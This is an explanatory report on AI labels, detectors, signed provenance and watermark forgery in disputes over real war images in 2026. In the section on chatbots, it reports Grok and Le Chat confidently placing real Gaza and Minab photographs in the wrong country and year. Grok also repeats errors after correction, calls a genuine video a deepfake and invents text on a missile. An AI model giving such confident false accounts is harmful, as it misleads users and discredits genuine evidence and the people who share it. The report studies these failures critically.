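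A photographer's best defence is the original. Some cameras save a RAW file, which holds the sensor's data before any processing. World Press Photo, a major photojournalism contest, asks for that file and the frames taken around it, because a forger would have to invent a consistent sequence. But many phone users never save RAW files, and photographers often lack them for older work. Souza's film camera never made one, though a negative would serve the same purpose. Contests could be less unfair if they announced in advance what evidence they will want and asked for it before disqualifying anyone.

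### Where editing becomes generation

An original photograph can prove that the photographer was there, but it cannot determine how much AI editing makes the finished picture "AI-made". Platforms and detector companies set different thresholds for that.

Adobe proposes the narrowest rule. Andy Parsons, who runs its Content Authenticity Initiative, told PetaPixel that platforms should label a picture as made with AI only when it is "wholly AI generated", and should let viewers see the full record of edits for anything else. This would have protected Paré and the photographer with the dust speck from the AI label. Adobe has a commercial interest in the rule because it sells editing tools. The more serious problem is that a real photograph of a ship with an AI-made missile strike added would get no label, and viewers would have to open the record to learn that the strike was added.

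ScamAI takes nearly the opposite approach and counts any trace of AI editing. This rule is easier for software to apply, and it may be accurate about the pixels. Image generators often redraw a whole picture when a user asks for a small change, so NewsGuard's lightly edited versions may have contained few of the camera's original pixels, though they still showed the same events. A reader who sees an AI verdict on such a picture could wrongly conclude that the events never took place, as happened with a genuine video of Israel's prime minister that appears to have been lightly edited. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can also create that impression on purpose.

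Measuring the altered area would not solve the problem. Widening the temple photograph changed a large part of the frame but not what it showed about the temple. Repainting the flag on an aircraft, one of the edits in NewsGuard's heavy set, changes far less of the picture and could lead viewers to blame the wrong country for an attack.

The photographer Tony Northrup argues in a comment quoted by PetaPixel that nobody cares which tool removed an object if the result is the same. He is right about edits like removing dust, and his argument also applies to deceptive edits. Someone can insert a missile into a photograph with ordinary cut-and-paste, and a label applied only to AI edits will miss it. The Biden clip that led to Meta's label was deceptive even though its maker had not used AI to alter it.

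Viewers mainly need to know whether an edit changed what the picture shows about the event. Meta's exemption for minor edits moves towards that test, and its examples are sensible. But the new rule also depends on whether people could mistake a picture for a real photo, and a real photograph with a few AI repairs still looks real because it is mostly unchanged. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram "AI creator" label* asks platforms to specify how much AI use makes content "AI-generated". Worked examples would help more than a percentage, especially for edits such as removing a lamppost or a bystander.

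Applying this test requires knowing what the camera recorded, which software cannot determine from the finished picture alone. Unlike a detector's percentage, a manifest can provide this information if it keeps the original and marks the altered region, which is why Young and colleagues want public tools to display both. Without the original, a platform can usually say only that it found signs of AI editing and does not know what changed.

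## Real war images dismissed with detector scores, false forensics and chatbot answers

The simplest way to dismiss a real photograph is to suggest, without evidence, that AI may have made it. In July 2026 a Fox News reporter asked President Trump about pictures of missile fragments at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. American strikes had hit the school on February 28, the first day of the war, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. The fragments appeared to come from Tomahawk missiles, which American forces use and Iran does not. Trump said it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". Novak (2026), in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, found no evidence that they were.

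Trump cited no detector score and pointed to no flaw in the pictures. During the same war, other people disputed real images using material that looked like evidence, including percentages, coloured maps and chatbot answers.

### What crying "fake" is worth

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, coined the term "liar's dividend" and described two ways AI fakes could help a guilty person. The person could produce a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, though somebody may expose it. Or they could call a real recording fake, which requires only an audience that knows convincing fakes exist. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the dividend to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so teaching people to spot them could also help liars.

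In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether the tactic helps those who use it. Each person saw a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript.

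Some people then saw no response from the politician, while others read a denial, written by the researchers, that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Everyone rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used video.

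| Politician's reply | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Denying a text story helped politicians substantially. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the story and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either denial. Even people who favoured the other party became slightly less opposed.

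Video was harder to deny. Schiff and colleagues could not establish why blaming opponents worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021. More people had heard of deepfakes by 2022, and that year's experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger.

Another of the experiments compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a simple denial. The claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the denial, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. So a politician may gain about as much from a simple denial as from claiming misinformation.

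A newer experiment found a much larger effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Those who then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. The group that read the deepfake claim was also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

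The two results conflict less directly than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician did something wrong. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings, so most of the gain may have come from not confessing.

Neither team showed people a detector score or a forensic image, so their results cover only the bare claim. Adding such evidence may make the claim more persuasive. Trump has an obvious interest in what hit the Minab school, while a percentage from a computer program seems to come from a neutral party. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, says in Chowdhury's *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that machine verification "feels more objective than human judgment".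 The person the picture embarrasses can also stay silent, because any stranger can run the test and post a screenshot. Rebutting the result takes more work too, since somebody has to explain what the test measures before explaining why the result is wrong.

### A 96.9% score for a real video

Rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died spread widely in the second week of the war. On March 12, 2026, he gave a video press briefing, and people shared a blurry still in which he seemed to have six fingers. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm. Grok, the chatbot built into X, still told users that the hand had six fingers and called this "a classic AI artifact".

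Three days later Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee at a café near Jerusalem and holding up both hands. An X account named Sprinter Press said an AI-detection app had found the video to be "96.9% created with AI", according to IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*. Blachez and colleagues found that anti-Israel and pro-Iran users were citing the same figure from the detector Hive as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

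Sprinter Press had mistaken Hive's probability that the video was AI-generated for the share of the video that AI had made. Even if the video had been AI-generated, that would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, because a living politician's staff can also use AI.

Hive's mistake probably came from the blurred background. Blachez and colleagues suggest someone had applied a filter or a light edit. Experts who examined the video for BOOM thought the person filming had used portrait mode, a phone setting that blurs whatever is behind the subject. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions, so the cause is unconfirmed. But the explanation fits NewsGuard's later audit, in which Hive passed every untouched news photograph and flagged about a quarter of those with improved lighting and blurred backgrounds.

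The best evidence that the video was real came from outside the file. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to footage of the same café from September 2025. Some sceptics claimed that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but two researchers at Northwestern University read the date as 2026.

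Most forensic tests also suggested that the video was real. GetReal Security, a deepfake-detection company, found no sign of AI in the sound or the pictures. WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams, which found no significant evidence of manipulation. Some of their tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. The Northwestern researchers' analysis of his videos gave mixed results. Someone who wanted to call the video fake could therefore have cited some of the experts' results, so it matters that the café's photographs and furniture supported the same conclusion as most of the tests.

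As with a flagged essay, the meaning of a detector score depends on the other evidence. If Hive's scores were accurate probabilities for a set of videos, half of them fake, a score of 96.9% would multiply the odds that a video was fake by about 31 (0.969 divided by 0.031). Someone who had seen the café's pictures might initially put the chance that the video was fake at 1%. The score should raise that to about 24%, which would justify a closer look but not an announcement that the prime minister was dead.

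### Heatmaps of Niloofar Square

On March 1 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath for the Student News Network, an Iranian outlet with ties to the state. A wire service distributed his pictures, and The Guardian and The Telegraph published them. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmap overlays" and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images".

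A heatmap in image forensics colours each part of a picture according to how irregular the software rates it. A person pasted into a crowd, for example, may show up in red. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the verification group MeVer, told anlen and Alimardani that these maps showed nothing meaningful in the pictures. He added that AI-image detectors usually judge a picture as a whole, while maps of small regions are used to find older kinds of tampering, such as Photoshop repairs.

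İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought that AI had generated the heatmaps themselves. She pointed to the legend, which read "Low / High / Map" and made no sense as a scale. Nobody has shown how the X user made the heatmaps, so the evidence only supports calling them "apparently fabricated". Even with a real heatmap, readers would have needed to know which program produced it and how that program performs on edited news photographs. The chatbot answers were no substitute, since a chatbot can write a confident opinion about a picture without running any forensic test.

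Kouchari had edited his photographs heavily, which may have made them look artificial. On March 2 he posted original and edited versions side by side on Instagram. The same young man, elderly man and girl in pyjamas appeared in identical positions in both, but the originals had flat, natural light. He wrote that he did not expect even raw files to persuade his accusers. He later deleted the post.

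Having two versions of a photograph is only moderate evidence that it is real, because a forger could make a dull "original" from a dramatic fake. The photographs by Hamid Vakili, a second photographer from the same wire service, are stronger evidence because they show other victims at the same spot seconds later.

A sceptic could fairly ask what the photographers were not allowed to show, since both men worked within a system that the Iranian state controls. But that control does not make the heatmaps any better as evidence that AI invented the people in their photos.

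### Error Level Analysis of a screenshot

On March 9, The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after Iran named Mojtaba Khamenei as its new supreme leader. The same day, an X account named the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI) called the picture "manufactured" in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views. ERFI says it was co-founded by an Australia-based scientist with a PhD. The thread's main evidence was an Error Level Analysis, a real forensic technique.

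The technique relies on the way the JPEG format discards fine detail to save space. Saving a JPEG again at the same quality usually changes it less than the first save did. An analyst therefore resaves the picture at a known quality and maps how much each pixel changes:

error = |value before resaving − value after resaving|

A figure pasted into an old JPEG may change more than its surroundings and look brighter on the map. But sharp edges and detailed textures also tend to look bright in an untouched photograph. The analyst has to compare similar areas, such as one face with another, and needs a file as close to the original as possible.

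ERFI used a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's interface still visible around the photograph. Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates online deception, documented the error in his newsletter, Indicator. Taking a screenshot creates a new image with new compression marks, and Demir told anlen and Alimardani that these don't show whether the original is real. Even on the right file, the technique would be a poor way to show that AI had generated the whole scene, because a wholly generated picture can have a uniform compression history, just as an untouched photograph can.

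ERFI also published a "normal map" of the screenshot, a kind of display Silverman calls "forensic cosplay". 3D graphics designers use normal maps to control how light falls on a surface. Applying the process to a flat photograph only turns changes in brightness into bright colours.

An invalid test does not show whether the photograph was genuine. The Times replied that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior", and PolitiFact separately found the picture authentic. People who disliked what the crowd implied could have made the better argument that even a real crowd does not show how many Iranians supported the new leader, or how many of those present had come freely.

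### Why chatbots put photographs in the wrong country

A chatbot can discredit a real photograph by misstating where and when it was taken, without calling it AI-made. On August 2, 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture in Gaza City of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, emaciated, in her mother's arms. When X users asked Grok about the picture that month, it identified her as a Yemeni child photographed in October 2018.

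Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that people then accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok had already said that another of al-Qattaa's pictures of a starving Gazan child was taken in Yemen in 2016, and internet users accused the French newspaper Libération, which had published it, of manipulating readers. Both photographs were recent and correctly described, but Grok's answers made Caron and the newspaper look as though they were passing off old pictures as new.

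A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture. If it finds none, the user knows the question is still open. A chatbot that relies on its training produces a likely description, and may do so even for a picture it has never encountered. It cannot have learned about a photograph taken after its training ended, but it may have learned from many older pictures of hungry children with captions that mentioned Yemen. That would explain the error, though Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, cautions that outsiders don't know exactly why a chatbot gives a particular answer.

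He also explains that arguing with it may not help, because a user's correction changes neither the training data nor the later tuning that determines which answers the model tends to give. Grok eventually gave an answer acknowledging its mistake about Mariam Dawwas, but repeated the mistake the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed her in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP articles. Two chatbots may agree only because they learned the same association.

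The same kind of error occurred again on the first day of the Iran war. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, a review by a Persian-language fact-checking site, reports that when users asked Grok about footage of the Minab school, it attributed the footage to the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When users asked about photographs of the rows of graves dug for the Minab victims, Grok sometimes placed them in Jakarta, Indonesia, and at other times gave a different explanation.

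The wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words in the question. Those words can matter more when war footage is blurry, cropped or fast-moving. Research by Factnameh and its partner Gazzetta found that some language models adopt a user's vocabulary and assumptions about cause and effect, while others resist them.

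A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Factnameh judged one video to be AI-generated. The video showed missiles falling on a city in a uniform pattern, with no sound on impact. When asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, and English and Arabic speakers who checked the video this way would have come away with different false beliefs.

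Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot only about what is visible, such as the text on a sign or the uniforms in the frame, and avoiding questions like "Is this real?" Answers to narrow questions give the user clues to check elsewhere, but they can still be wrong. When users asked Grok to read the writing on a missile in one doctored image, it answered "Death to Israel", which did not appear there.

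### Several sides used the same doubt

Supporters of Iran dismissed the café video, while critics of its government dismissed the photographs from Tehran. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the Minab graves, and some opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated, though later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, point out that Iran had long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. Now other people were dismissing Iran's evidence, and bereaved families had to prove that their children had died.

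Trump made a similar claim in March about footage of a huge rally for Iran's assassinated supreme leader, calling it "totally AI-generated" and saying the rally never took place. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes propagandists who used AI to invent large fires on an American aircraft carrier while dismissing inconvenient authentic broadcasts as AI fakes. On the other side, the research group Citizen Lab had found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government, according to its *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026).

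Some people who spread false accusations were sincere. Thousands of people had good reason to distrust Iranian state media or Israeli officials, and many probably believed the heatmaps or the Hive score. The term "liar's dividend" fits less well when a stranger misreads a detector and a politician's enemies share the result because they like it than when a politician calls a recording fake while knowing it is real. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime information, told BOOM that people who learn that one piece of their evidence is wrong often "just move straight to the next".

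The same habit can hurt ordinary people. Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. He spent hours insisting that he was real. His accusers had noticed garbled English on his blanket. Such text is a well-known flaw in AI pictures, but it is also common on cheap textiles, whose makers use English lettering as decoration.

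### Detection also exposed real fakes

Suspicion was reasonable, because the war produced many fakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most such fakes favoured Iran. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that a BBC journalist tracking the false footage thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes by March 4.

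Detectors helped to expose some of the fakes. BOOM used DeepFake-o-Meter, a tool from a University at Buffalo lab, on a video that claimed to show Netanyahu's death. The tool gave a high probability that both the pictures and the sound were synthetic, according to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video*. The fact-checkers also found inconsistencies in how things looked and behaved. People could identify other fakes without a detector, such as pictures of American soldiers whom Iran had supposedly captured, which still had Gemini's logo in the corner.

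Detection can work well, as it did with a pair of satellite images that the Tehran Times presented as an American base before and after an Iranian attack. The German broadcaster DW found that the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. An analysis tool, ImageWhisperer, also flagged repetitive debris and damage that did not fit the radar equipment shown. Its result agreed with the comparison of the images, which anyone could repeat.

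Iran had attacked the base, and authentic satellite images showed the damage. The fake could have misled people about what the damage looked like and, once DW had exposed it, about whether the attack had happened at all. Correctly identifying one image as AI-generated does not show whether other evidence of the same event is real.

AI-generated pictures from Iran also misled professional newsrooms, including DW, as Baig and Kietzmann (2026) admit in *Fact check*. Journalists became suspicious of several images from an agency named SalamPix, and media companies found many more when they searched its material. This weakens one possible defence of Kouchari's photographs, which is that a wire service distributed them and well-known newspapers printed them. Vakili's separate pictures of the scene are better evidence than publication in either newspaper.

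### How far the corrections travelled

The false analyses probably reached many more people than the corrections did, but nobody seems to have measured the gap properly. ERFI's thread had over 600,000 views, and Kouchari's comparison of his originals had 615 likes before he deleted it. These figures can't be used to estimate the gap, because they come from different disputes on different platforms and far more people view a post than like it. Anlen and Alimardani concluded that ERFI's claim had reached a vastly larger audience than any correction would, but they gave no audience figure for the Times's reply.

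The figures for the Netanyahu rumour have a similar limitation. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17. That count can include jokes and denials. One post containing the phrase drew 8.3 million views, and it was about an American official whom the president had called away during a television interview. There is no comparable total for the fact-checks.

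Some people who looked for a correction found another false claim. Grok repeated the six-finger claim after fact-checkers had answered it, then said of the café video, "This is a deepfake", according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* When Netanyahu posted another video of himself greeting people outdoors, his ring seemed to vanish in some frames, almost certainly because of compression or dropped frames. X's Community Notes feature lets users add short notes that give context to misleading posts. One such note cited the ring and called the real video fake, and readers could easily have mistaken it for a fact-check.

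The Iranian government had cut internet traffic to about 1% of its usual level from the first day of the war, so Iranians had little chance to see a correction or supply one. People who had been at Niloofar Square or in Minab could hardly join the argument about whether the pictures were real.

Corrections can work when people see them. In another experiment on politicians' false claims of misinformation, a fact-check could eliminate the support the politicians gained from those claims. But the participants saw the fact-check because the researchers showed it to them. Chesney and Citron cite a study in which Facebook users who had read a fake story almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it.

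Human rights groups have therefore begun to verify their footage before anyone disputes it. Gregory told Chowdhury that the groups now assume someone will call any damning recording AI-generated, and that they use WITNESS's network of forensic experts to prepare an answer in advance. This should help them reply to accusations faster, though it won't help a bystander who doesn't have the support of such an organisation.

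## Whether signed provenance and watermarks can mislead

If Kouchari's camera had signed his photographs of Niloofar Square, he could have answered the heatmaps with original files that anyone could check. A valid signature is usually better evidence than a detector score, because a forger cannot produce one just by making an image look real. But a signature can still mislead if the camera signs the wrong thing or the checking software skips a step. Both happened after September 2025, when a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign pictures it had not taken.

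### Checking a signed photograph

Suppose a news agency receives a signed photograph of a flooded street. The checking software, called a validator, first reads the manifest, which might give a camera model, a date and a list of edits. These statements don't prove anything yet, since anyone can write a manifest.

The validator then checks the signature. The signer has a secret key, and the certificate that comes with the manifest contains the matching public key. The validator uses the public key to check whether someone signed exactly these statements with the secret key. If a forger later changed the camera model or deleted a mention of AI, the check would fail. A pass shows which key made the signature, but not who used it or whether the statements were true.

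Anyone can create a certificate on a home computer and make a mathematically valid signature with it. The validator therefore looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. If the issuer is there, an approved organisation has vouched for the signer. But someone may since have gained use of the signing key or found a flaw in the camera, so a careful validator also checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate (cancelled it early). C2PA's rules make that check optional. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) call this a flaw. Their team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, and carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA.

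Finally, the validator computes a hash of the file and compares it with the one in the manifest. A match shows that nobody has changed the part of the file that the hash covers, which may not be the whole file. C2PA lets signers leave some data outside the hash so that, for example, a photographer can later remove a location without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left its location data outside the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

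If every check passes, the agency knows that the protected part of the file is what the key holder signed. It still has to trust that the camera was pointing at a real street, that its clock was right and that its software recorded every edit. For instance, the photographer might have photographed a screen. Sony advertises a 3D check in its *Camera Authenticity Solution* that can distinguish a real subject from a flat image on a screen, but that check wouldn't detect a staged scene, which is also three-dimensional.

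### The Nikon Z6III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released a software update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. About a week later, a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera would also sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his first demonstration, a graphic he had made in Photoshop that read "Hacked by Horshack!" The signed graphic passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

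Horshack used a camera mode that can build a new picture from an existing image file. The camera signed the result without checking where that file came from, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography. The validator correctly reported that the signature was genuine, the certificate came from a trusted issuer and the hash matched. But people would take the signature to mean that the camera had photographed the scene, when it meant only that the camera had produced the file. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse unsigned pictures in that mode or stop signing what the mode produced.

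Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from getting certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). A camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate, so anyone who wanted to misuse the flaw could stay offline. An honest photographer who stayed offline might not know the certificate had been revoked, because a camera that has not reconnected after a revocation still displays its certificate as valid, according to Nikon's manual page *New Setup Menu Item*.

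Nikon also told customers that the certificates loaded onto their cameras before the suspension would become invalid. This was probably unavoidable, because the flaw dated from the launch and Nikon had no earlier signatures it could safely keep. But honest users lost their evidence too. Nikon's email said the credentials on their existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

A revocation protects people only if validators check for it, and in 2025 the available tools did not check by default. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (2025) notes that Nikon could not change this itself. When Horshack forced a tool to check for revocation, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validation program, to make the check automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly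 could".

Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, later gave two validators an AI image that a Z6III had signed. Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, although both were on C2PA's list of conforming products. Someone spreading the image could have cited Adobe's result as proof that a camera took it, and a sceptic who checked with Verifieddit would not have learned why the results differed.

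Nikon promised to announce on its website when the service returns, but apparently had not done so by early December 2026. The manual still explains how to load a certificate onto the camera, but the page is undated and does not show that the service is running. heise online's *Photo news* argues that the companies in the Content Authenticity Initiative should test one another's new camera software for such gaps. That seems sensible because one company's mistake can make readers distrust every company's signatures.

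### Why it matters where the signing happens

In Microsoft's study, Young and colleagues treat a company's data centre as the safest place to sign, which helps explain why the Nikon problem was so hard to contain. A company that generates and signs an image on its own servers knows that the image is AI-made. The staff who run the signing program have good reason to protect it, and outsiders cannot easily change it.

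The owner of an ordinary computer can alter the program that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the key to put a genuine signature on false statements. Young and colleagues expect signing on such devices to leave some AI content without a manifest and to mark some real content as synthetic. They worry that these mistakes will also reduce trust in signatures from data centres.

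One remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a device's hardware that runs programs the owner cannot alter. But if a false picture gets into the enclave, the enclave will still give it a valid signature. Horshack exploited a similar weakness when he got a Nikon camera to sign another picture without needing Nikon's key. A signing camera therefore has to protect the path from the sensor to the signature as well as the key.

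Malicious software could also intercept the result of a validator on a user's own device and show a different one. Young and colleagues consider this less serious than false signing, because someone who tampers with their own validator mainly deceives themselves. A screenshot of the altered result could still deceive other people, so rerunning the check is safer than trusting a screenshot.

### Microsoft's three attacks

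Young and colleagues work through three attacks to see what the public would be shown. In one, a trivial AI edit lets someone dismiss a whole photograph. Meta's label on retouched photographs had much the same effect without an attacker. Showing readers the original and the changed region can help only if the editing program records the region and the platform keeps that record. Young and colleagues accept that a full history may not fit in a social media feed, so they want users to be able to download it or open it in another tool.

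That remedy fails if the attacker leaves out the original and signs a copy as fully synthetic. The photographer would then need to show that the real picture came first. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers might one day deposit their signed manifests in a shared system, where someone who doubted the picture could find the earlier, dated manifest. Nobody has yet settled who would run such a system or who could search it.

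The second attack makes an AI image look real. The attacker removes the image's manifest and watermark, then attaches a new manifest that labels the image as a camera photo and signs it with a stolen certificate. A good validator should refuse the file once someone has reported the theft and the maintainers of the trust list have acted. Young and colleagues warn that until then, even a validator that shows the public only high-confidence results may display the false label. The Nikon case was worse in one respect, because some validators still accepted the signatures after the problem was public.

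In the third attack, someone alters the date on a real photograph. Young and colleagues propose that validators ignore any date that the camera wrote but did not sign.

A signed file can also display the wrong date. C2PA lets a signer add a timestamp from an independent service to show when the file was signed. Golaszewski and colleagues used formal methods, which test a protocol's rules mathematically, and found that the camera and the validator could end up with different timestamps for the same signature. This can happen because the signed data does not refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. When the team did this to an image, validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original. To fix this, they propose putting a signed statement of the time inside the protected record.

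### Sixty possible results

Young and colleagues' list of 60 combinations allows three possible results for the manifest, which may match the file, fail to match it or be missing. There are five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, including a failure to reach the database. Multiplying these gives 75, but the study lists only 60. Counting the entries in its appendix gives this breakdown:

| Result of the check | Combinations |
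|---|---|
| High confidence: the attached manifest matches the file | 16 |
| High confidence: the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches | 4 |
| Low confidence | 10 |
| Lowest confidence | 18 |
| Provenance cannot be asserted | 12 |

The four watermark cases are the best argument for linking the two technologies. In two of them, the file has lost its manifest, and the watermark leads the checker to a stored copy. In the other two, the file's manifest does not match, perhaps because an attacker swapped it, and the watermark leads back to the right one. Checking only the attached manifest would reveal nothing useful in any of these cases.

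Recovery still requires an exact copy of the signed file, so a cropped or compressed picture does not reach high confidence even if its watermark survives. But an investigator could compare it with the stored original to see what changed.

High confidence in this table means that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues can treat those statements as accurate only when Microsoft itself made and signed the image in its data centre. When the statements come from a third-party editing program or a camera, their accuracy isn't guaranteed, even if the result is the same green.

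### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

In Microsoft's procedure, a validator that finds a matching manifest can stop without looking for a watermark. The manifest is enough to establish whether the file has changed since signing, but the watermark may contradict the origin recorded in the manifest. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* how this contradiction can arise without anyone breaking a signature.

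Nemecek and colleagues took AI-generated images with an invisible AI watermark and attached a signed manifest to them. The manifest recorded an edit in a photo program but omitted the field for AI origin, which C2PA's rules do not require signers to fill in. A validator would find an intact manifest with no mention of AI, while a watermark detector would identify the same picture as AI-made. As far as the researchers know, no checking system in use compares the two results.

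They propose a joint check that does. To test it, they generated 500 images and prepared them in four ways, with neither signal, each signal alone, or both. They also compressed, cropped or otherwise degraded watermarked copies, as social media might, before signing them. The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least 75% of a 256-bit code. An unmarked image would match about 50% by chance. The joint check sorted all 3,500 files correctly.

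This is good evidence that a program can notice the conflict, but the test was easier than real use would be. All the images came from one generator and had the same watermark, whose code the detector already knew. A public tool would need access to many companies' detectors. Nemecek and colleagues also deliberately used homemade certificates, because they were studying the missing statement rather than how to obtain a certificate. A validator with a trust list would have flagged the signer as unknown, so an attacker would still need a trusted signer to produce the most convincing version.

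A conflict between the two signals does not show which one is wrong. The signer may have concealed that AI generated the picture. The picture may instead be a real photograph that someone retouched with an AI tool, in which case both signals could be accurate as far as they go. Someone may also have forged the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues call a file with this conflict an "authenticated fake", but that term is too strong if the picture is a retouched photograph or the watermark is forged.

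A platform that used that term as a label would make another reversal attack possible. An attacker could add a forged AI watermark to a real photograph and then get the altered copy signed. The copy would need a new signature because adding the watermark changes the pixels, so the original hash no longer matches. The joint check would then label the photograph as fake. The photographer could rebut this with the camera's signed original, but only if they had one. A public tool would be safer if it displayed both results and stated that they conflict.

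Microsoft's list of 60 doesn't include this kind of file, where the attached manifest matches the content but the watermark leads to a record that doesn't. Young and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. This case would be worth adding, because their recommendation to combine manifests with watermarks will make such conflicts more common.

### Forging a watermark

Many experimental watermarks for AI images hide a pattern in the random noise the generator starts from. To check a picture, the detector works backwards from the finished image to estimate that noise, then uses a secret key to look for the pattern. People without the key cannot recognise the pattern, but they can estimate the noise in the same way and transfer it to another picture. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this attack in *Reject and Report*, in which the forger either adds the watermark to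 an existing picture or generates a new picture that carries it.

The best existing defence they tested accepted up to 55.0% of the forged watermarks on existing pictures and up to 46.2% of those on newly generated ones. These rates, the highest in the study, show what a well-equipped attacker could do, because the forgers had the image generator used by the watermark's owner. Adding a forged watermark to an existing picture is the greater danger for photographers, because it could make a real photograph appear AI-made. Generating a new picture with a stolen watermark would mainly harm the company that owns the watermark, which could appear responsible for offensive or misleading images.

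Earlier watermarks did worse. In a test of 100 pairs of pictures, *PP-Mark* (2026) found that the detector for Tree-Ring accepted 92% to 97% of forgeries and the detector for Gaussian Shading accepted all of them, even though both were set to accept only 1% of clean pictures. A watermark detector can therefore have a low false positive rate on ordinary pictures and still accept almost every forgery.

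Wang and colleagues propose a watermark that also contains a coded summary of what the picture shows. If a forger moves the watermark to another picture, the summary no longer matches, and the detector reports a forgery. This reduced forgers' success rate to 0% for existing pictures and at most 1.8% for new ones. Reporting the attempt matters because, under the older defence, a failed forgery looks like any picture without a watermark, so the company never learns of the attack.

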